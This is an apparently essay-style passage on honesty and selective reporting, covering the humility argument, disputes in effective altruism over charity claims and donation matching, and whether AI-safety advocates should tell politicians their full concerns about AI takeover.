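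The three writers add an argument from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize. Suppose a speaker compares five ways of putting something, each of which would do 100 units of good, and misjudges each by 50 units up or down with equal probability. On average, the best-looking one will seem to do about 147 units, because at least one of the five is almost certain to be overestimated. The more carefully a speaker picks the most effective message, the more likely the choice rests on an error. Speakers also get poor feedback, because perceptive listeners who spot a sales pitch seldom say so.

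Deep honesty has plenty of exceptions. One of the three tried more or less this approach with border officials on the way to a conference, and it backfired when the officials questioned them for half an hour. A reader objected that deep honesty differs little from ordinary honesty once it allows for tact, harm and confidentiality. Another pointed out that a candid applicant for funding will lose to a more confident one unless funders reward candour. Hoffman's argument faces the same difficulty, because a funder who punishes candour is a bad judge of applications.

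A definition proposed on LessWrong in 2026 gives a more exact account of when a selection of true facts is deceptive. Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth, as she understands it. In symbols, her statement *s* deceives him if:

E[−log *p*(*ω* | *s*)] > E[−log *p*(*ω*)]

Here *ω* is the true state of the world, *p* is the probability Bob gives it, and E is the average Alice expects. Suppose she thinks a plan has a 70% chance of working and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. With logarithms to base 2, she expects his surprise to be 1 bit. If she gives him an honest account and he raises his estimate to 70%, it falls to 0.88 bits. If she tells him only the good news and he becomes 95% sure, it rises to 1.35 bits, because he will be very surprised if the plan fails. She has deceived him even if every fact she gave him was true and he never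 finds out.

Under a simpler definition, Alice deceives Bob if she expects to move his beliefs further from her own. But a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist may expect the cardiologist to reach a view that is very different from the patient's own and closer to the truth. The simpler definition would wrongly count this as deception. Hoffman's patient with the sore neck is in a similar position. A speaker who takes the humility argument seriously should sometimes expect that informing someone honestly will end in disagreement.

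But under this definition, whether Alice deceives Bob depends on her own beliefs. Suppose she is 90% sure of the plan, and her one-sided pitch raises Bob's confidence from 50% to 99%. She expects his surprise to fall from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so by this definition she hasn't deceived him. If she was overconfident, Bob is now almost certain of something doubtful and has heard none of the reasons to question it. So avoiding deception in this sense wouldn't be enough to satisfy Hoffman. He would also object if Alice extracted a promise from Bob without changing his beliefs.

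### The case for lying

One dissenter on LessWrong has argued that people there are too honest, and that they should judge speech by its consequences, like any other action. On this view, a traveller who hands bandits the gold in his pockets and says that's all he has is right to lie about the gold in his sock. A more awkward example is a skilled engineer, obsessed with widgets, who applies for a job designing them. He has learned from earlier interviews that answering honestly about his enthusiasm makes him seem insane or dishonest, and loses him jobs that employers would do well to give him.

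The dissenter's rule is to lie by default whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms, including lost credibility, revenge, damage to valuable institutions and prison. The dissenter admits that nobody can do this calculation, and says people should make up a number and act on it. In the dissenter's view, a perfect record of honesty is less valuable than it seems, because a sincere false alarm about a wolf is as useless to the village as a lie. Someone with unusually accurate beliefs can therefore tell quite a few lies and still be more reliable than most people. The dissenter also argues that a community that takes its members at their word attracts manipulators, so it should check claims instead.

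The humility argument answers the general rule well. The dissenter's list of costs leaves out what the listener would have contributed, which is lost even if nobody discovers the lie. An overconfident speaker will make up the wrong number, and the lie keeps the listener from correcting it. The point about sincere mistakes helps Hoffman. If honest people are often wrong, listeners need reasons they can check, and a good lie is designed to survive their checking. Distrust of speakers doesn't count against him either, since he argues that speakers should trust listeners. Even a community that verifies everything depends on its members to disclose the evidence.

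The humility argument gives no reason to be honest with the bandits, whose interests are opposed to the traveller's, and only a weak reason to be honest in the job interview. The engineer might be wrong about what the employer needs, but the interviewer is also a poor judge of candour. A reader suggested that the engineer say he enjoys designing widgets so much that other people find it strange, but the dissenter replied that few people could come up with such a line on the spot. The argument is also weak against small lies about private feelings, such as claiming to like someone's hat, because speakers are seldom wrong about their own taste and the listener usually has nothing to correct.

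The dissenter's most interesting claim is that learning to lie makes people more honest with themselves. Someone who feels bound to say what they believe may avoid believing anything their friends would dislike, while a practised liar can privately abandon a false belief and still profess it in public. Yudkowsky had heard a similar proposal and called it "a terrible solution", mainly because he thought it bad for the soul and for cooperation. The dissenter found these reasons unconvincing. The humility argument gives a more practical objection, which is that the new belief may also be wrong, and friends who don't know about it can't explain why it is wrong.

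## What does it imply for effective altruism and AI-safety advocacy?

The humility argument implies that overselling is risky for a movement that recruits people and money, even when the cause is good, because supporters who hear only the pitch can't point out its mistakes. People in EA were already arguing about this when Hoffman wrote his post.

On 11 January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin published "EA Has A Lying Problem". She quoted online comments by people in EA and argued that the movement did not value honesty enough. One of her worries was close to Hoffman's. If altruists exaggerate the merits of whatever they think does the most good, and encourage the public to exaggerate further, their mistakes grow like a financial bubble until a popular bad idea gets most of the money. She thought bad ideas would fail sooner if altruists criticised each other's best guesses.

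Constantin corrected herself five days later. She wrote that none of the comments she had quoted were lies, and that "dishonesty" would have been a better word. She said she had also exaggerated for effect, but she still thought there was enough evidence to be suspicious. She had oversold a case she believed in, much the same fault she saw in EA. Because she had quoted her evidence, readers could compare it with her conclusions and tell her so. Young (2022), in *EA has a lying problem*, disliked her title but still ranked the post among the best three or so criticisms of EA he had read.

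### Accuracy and the intent to inform

In *Between honesty and perjury*, Hoffman thought Constantin's complaint was important and wanted to state it more precisely. He used an example from outside EA, a New York Times report that only a third of a panel of economists thought school vouchers would make students better off. The figure was right (36%), but the article left out that only 19% disagreed. The blogger Scott Alexander wanted a correction. The economist Noah Smith replied that there was nothing to correct, because the article contained no false statement.

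Smith's standard, factual accuracy, works in a courtroom, where each side has a motive to bring out what the other omits. Newspaper readers can't count on hearing the other side, so Hoffman argues they must rely on the writer's intent to inform. If they catch a writer withholding something relevant, they should trust that writer less even after a correction, because a writer who only has to fix the omissions people notice will learn to make less noticeable ones.

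In a 13 January comment under the post, Hoffman criticised altruists who feel responsible for everything and therefore entitled to control everyone. If other people can act well on their own judgement, he wrote, keeping facts from them does harm by leaving potential allies less informed, whether or not it also reduces trust. This is the core of the humility argument, which he gave its own post about three weeks later.

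Holly Elmore, an EA member whom Constantin quoted, put the opposing view well. She asked how many lives the extra respect is worth if persuading easy marks to pledge money saves more lives than persuading fewer people respectfully. Hoffman's argument provides an answer that doesn't depend on the value of respect. The persuader has assumed that the donations will save lives, and the easy marks are the people least likely to notice if that assumption is wrong.

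### Consulting the people you criticise

One of the disputed cases began when Alyssa Vance discussed the drawbacks of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away 10% of one's income for life. Ben Todd, the head of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that critics show their posts to the organisation concerned before publishing. He also said that answering such points in public took time and did little for growth or fundraising.

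Hoffman called this a tax on criticism, because nobody asked people who praised EA organisations to do the same. He thought an organisation that wants a higher standard for criticism than for praise is claiming a right to misinform, unless it promises to disclose its own weaknesses so fully that readers hardly need critics. An organisation too busy to answer criticism can't keep that promise.

Todd replied to Constantin that he wanted critics to check their facts, not to ask permission, and that false criticism had destroyed organisations. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement, said he had come to see it as a mistake each time he had published criticism without first showing it to its subject. Small errors give a defensive reader an excuse to ignore the rest. Constantin's own post supports them both. According to Aceso Under Glass, she had misquoted someone and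 misdescribed his position, which she could have avoided by contacting him.

The humility argument supports Todd here, because critics can be wrong too and the organisation often knows things they don't. But consultation can hide information from everyone else. Hoffman imagined a charity that ignores complaints for years, then quickly fixes the problem after seeing a draft of a damaging post. The critic drops the section, and the public trusts the charity more because it seems to have corrected itself.

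Asking for more careful criticism also reduces how much of it gets published. In the discussion under *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (Raemon, 2017), one EA supporter said they had several criticisms they would probably never publish, because making them socially safe would mean weakening them or spending too much time on them. Another reader said at least a dozen people were in the same position. Raemon (Raymond Arnold) suggested giving organisations about a week to respond, but no power to stop publication. That seems a sensible compromise, especially if people who write praise also check their facts. Young offers one reason to be a little stricter with critics: criticism tends to stay in people's minds too long, while praise fades.

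### The leafleting page

The other case involved Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities. ACE wrote on its leafleting page that the evidence for handing out leaflets was "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". A reader could easily take this to mean that the evidence was strong. ACE admitted elsewhere that the evidence was very weak, and Hoffman said there was no experimental evidence in favour and some against. ACE's claim may well have been true, since the evidence for other methods was also poor, but it didn't help donors judge whether leaflets worked.

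ACE denied any intent to deceive. In a formal response in the *Building Cooperative Epistemology* thread, it said it had assumed that interested people would read the whole report and find the caveats. It added a longer disclaimer, removed an online calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare, and updated its public list of mistakes. A staff member said that ACE's researchers had been fairly clear among themselves in 2014 that the evidence was weak, but the communications staff had failed to convey this to donors. This is a common way for selective reporting to happen without anyone planning it.

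Another participant thought EA came out of the dispute rather well, because other people had challenged every example at the time and EA organisations usually admitted their errors. The leafleting example only partly supports this, because ACE was slow to act on criticism. Aceso Under Glass had criticised the page in 2015, but ACE added the disclaimer only after Constantin's post in January 2017.

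Arnold raised a more practical objection to Hoffman's standard. He said that writing precisely enough never to mislead anyone is exhausting, and that reading the result is worse. If the community punishes ordinary imprecision as dishonesty, other institutions may decide that openness isn't worth the trouble. He had worked at an organisation that couldn't publish even foundations' favourable reviews of charities, because the foundations feared scrutiny. These are real problems, but adding a short caveat beside the main claim on the leafleting page would have taken little effort. One reader suggested showing a page to people hired online and then asking them questions about it, which is a good way to find out where caveats are needed.

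### Matching donations

In a typical matching campaign, a large donor promises to match other people's gifts up to some limit. Hoffman complained in a post that the large donor would often have given the money anyway. Even when the match is real, both parties tend to take credit for the same dollars.

His example has two strangers, Carl and Denise, who each have $1 to give. Charity A does 3 units of good per dollar and charity B does 2. Without a match, they both give to A and do 6 units of good in total. Charity B then asks Carl to offer a match. Carl reasons that his dollar will attract another, so giving to B will do 4 units of good instead of the 3 his dollar would do at A. Denise sees the offer and reasons the same way. Together they take credit for $4, but B receives only $2, which does 4 units of good instead of 6.

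Each donor has counted the other's dollar as a gain and forgotten that it would have done 3 units of good at A. Both knew that A was better, but the match led them to ignore this. Any charity can also use matching as a pitch, however bad its programme, which makes it a clear case of generic persuasion.

The harm depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. In a companion example, Alice and Bob would each have spent $1 on ice cream, but a match gets them both to give to a charity they both care about, which they both prefer. Hoffman suspected that gifts more often replace other gifts, but he offered no data.

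GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, reports in *Our experiments to raise more money for people in poverty* (2024) that people who received an email offering a match were three to five times as likely to donate as people whose email didn't offer one. Whether the match multiplied gifts by 1.5, 2 or 3 made no significant difference. If donors were mainly calculating their impact, the largest multiplier should have attracted more of them. The size of the match still mattered somewhat, since a multiplier of 1.1 raised 40% less than a multiplier of 2.

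GiveDirectly acknowledges in a footnote that many donors who fund its matches would give anyway. It says it will keep offering matches because they raise more money for people in poverty. A critic on the EA Forum objected that donors who visit the charity's front page don't see this footnote. Another reader replied that most donors act on passing impulses, so if effective charities give up marketing gimmicks, less effective ones will get the money.

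That reply is somewhat persuasive, since GiveDirectly has good evidence for its programme and impulsive donors are unlikely to correct it. But every charity that believes in itself can make the same argument. The argument also works only if matches attract money that would otherwise go to ice cream or worse charities, and the email tests did not measure this.

Some matches do make the large donor's gift depend on what other donors do. GiveDirectly once offered monthly donors a match that would release $25,000 if 50 of them increased their gifts. Only 34 did, so the charity did not release the money. *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma?* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel promised $250,000 to the animal-charity platform FarmKind if his listeners gave the same amount. They gave more than that. If Patel would otherwise have kept the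 money, his listeners caused the extra gift, though they can't each take credit for the full $250,000.

FarmKind's usual system is harder to assess. A donor splits a gift between a favourite charity and one that FarmKind recommends, and FarmKind adds a bonus to both from a fund that other people have already paid into. Kaufman (2024), in *FarmKind's Illusory Offer*, described a simplified version in which a donor gives $75 to each charity and a $30 fund adds $15 to each. The recommended charity would have received the whole $30 anyway, so the donor's $150 leaves the favourite charity $90 better off and the recommended charity $60 better off, as if the donor had given those amounts with no bonus.

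FarmKind replied that it avoids the word "matching", explains the system on its website, and makes donors tick a box confirming that they understand the bonus is prepaid. It argued that using up the fund encourages people to refill it, much as buying a chicken leads a grocer to order more. It admitted that people who skim would probably misunderstand, but thought that more warnings would make the form too cumbersome. It agreed that double-counting was likely but thought the harm was probably very small, and said it would stop using specific figures in the way its critics had objected to.

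This is much more disclosure than most fundraisers offer, but a ticked box is weak evidence that anyone has understood it. Testing whether hired readers understand it would be more reliable than either side's intuition. FarmKind has since reported that its platform as a whole raised 13.27 times what it spent in 2025. But it estimated its net counterfactual multiplier, which accounts for what would have happened without the platform, at only 2.94.

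The exchange also illustrates the case for consulting people before criticising them. Kaufman had sent FarmKind a draft, but the email went to its spam folder. After publication, FarmKind pointed out several misunderstandings, which he corrected.

### Should AI-safety advocates say what they really think?

AI-safety advocates have had a similar argument about what to tell politicians. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would already have stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, but publicly supported milder measures that seemed politically feasible. One example was responsible scaling policies, in which developers commit to stronger safety measures as their models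 become more capable.

Leahy and Alfour defined lying to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". They thought that hiding beliefs in this way made those who openly called for a stop look like a fringe, which made it harder for everyone else to be candid. They also warned that political manoeuvring has more unintended consequences than people expect.

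Some of the people they criticised said the criticism was factually wrong. Paul Christiano, a researcher they accused of conspicuous silence, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another critic said that many of the people in question expected policies short of a pause to bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%. People who expected this could sincerely support scaling policies.

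Other critics objected to the definition. One pointed out that he didn't tell everyone about his weekly iron supplement, and that nobody would call this a lie even though people would assume he took none. Another said that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. *On lies and liars*, Alfour's follow-up, mentions a critic who argued that leaving something out can't be a lie, because the courtroom oath makes witnesses promise separately to tell "the whole truth".

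The critics are probably right about the word, but Hoffman's comparison with the courtroom shows why the omission can still matter. Witnesses can leave things out because an opposing lawyer will ask about them. In a policy debate, a company that opposes regulation has no reason to tell officials that advocates are also worried about human extinction. Officials may never hear it unless another advocate tells them.

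One long reply to Leahy and Alfour described how this happens. The writer had spoken to a number of people in AI policy and thought most of them worried more about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, than about terrorists using AI to design bioweapons. But they talked to officials about bioweapons, which the officials could more easily take seriously. They did believe bioweapons were a danger, so they were reporting their concerns selectively rather than making them up. The AI policy writer Dean Ball has described doing something similar on another question. He told an interviewer that his public writing had stressed benefits for innovation, which he believed were real, although his underlying motive was a long-term concern about power.

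Leahy and Alfour don't cite Hoffman, and their critics don't seem to either, so applying the humility argument here is an inference. The argument fits the bioweapons example well. An official who hears only about bioweapons might sensibly tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. That could help a great deal against bioweapons and do almost nothing about takeover, and the official wouldn't know that anything was missing. If the advocate is wrong about takeover, the official has no chance to explain why. The advocate also can't learn from the official's agreement whether the takeover argument is any good.

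But advocates can be wrong about politics as well as about AI. The same writer thought that inexperienced advocates could discredit a good policy. For example, they might get basic facts wrong and annoy congressional staff, who then dismiss the same idea when a serious organisation proposes it six months later. Staff are busy and often judge a proposal by who supports it. The writer had also heard second-hand that one person lost standing in Washington after admitting to serious concern about AI takeover. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the participant OliviaJ said she had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington.

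Humility therefore gives newcomers a reason to defer, within limits, to people who know how Congress works. Political experience helps someone predict which arguments politicians will consider, but it is little help in judging whether AI takeover is likely. And if nearly everyone with experience avoids the subject, they have little evidence about how raising it would go. The writer worried that established advocates were pressing newcomers to be equally guarded, which would keep that evidence scarce.

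Supporters of the guarded approach often say that people would answer honestly if asked directly. One critic doubted this, citing a Senate hearing where Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, answered "I don't know" to a question about the risk from AGI. Matheny then recommended safety standards, audits and control of computing supply chains, which he thought worthwhile whether AGI was near or far. Another reader thought it a stretch to call the answer a lie. Matheny may simply have been uncertain, but even a rough range would have given the senators an estimate to question.

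The best suggestion in the discussion was for organisations to state both what they would ideally like and what they are asking for now. An advocate can then campaign for a modest bill without hiding the larger worry, and officials can see how far the bill falls short of the ideal. But a commenter on davekasten's shortform was planning a submission to a policy consultation that would mention job losses and stolen AI technology but perhaps not extinction. The commenter also thought that any request for a slowdown would be wasted.

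### What happened when insiders spoke bluntly

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote bluntly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a special committee, and a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence.

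This suggests that politicians won't always dismiss people who mention extinction. But the Republican leaders of Congress showed little urgency. One senior Democrat, who supported a special committee on AI, told Solender anonymously that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. By late October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington had begun to lose patience with AI leaders in general. Coxon was also unusual because she was an insider who had given up money to speak, so politicians might be less receptive to an ordinary advocate.

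The software engineer Bryan Cantrill accused Coxon and others of spreading unjustified fear. Willison (2026) quotes his complaint that when people ask how AI would kill everyone, the answers rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation". Whether or not he is right about the risk, candour alone doesn't answer his complaint. Advocates can honestly tell officials that many researchers fear extinction, but to find a mistake in that belief, officials also need to know the steps of the argument, the evidence for each one, and where other experts disagree.
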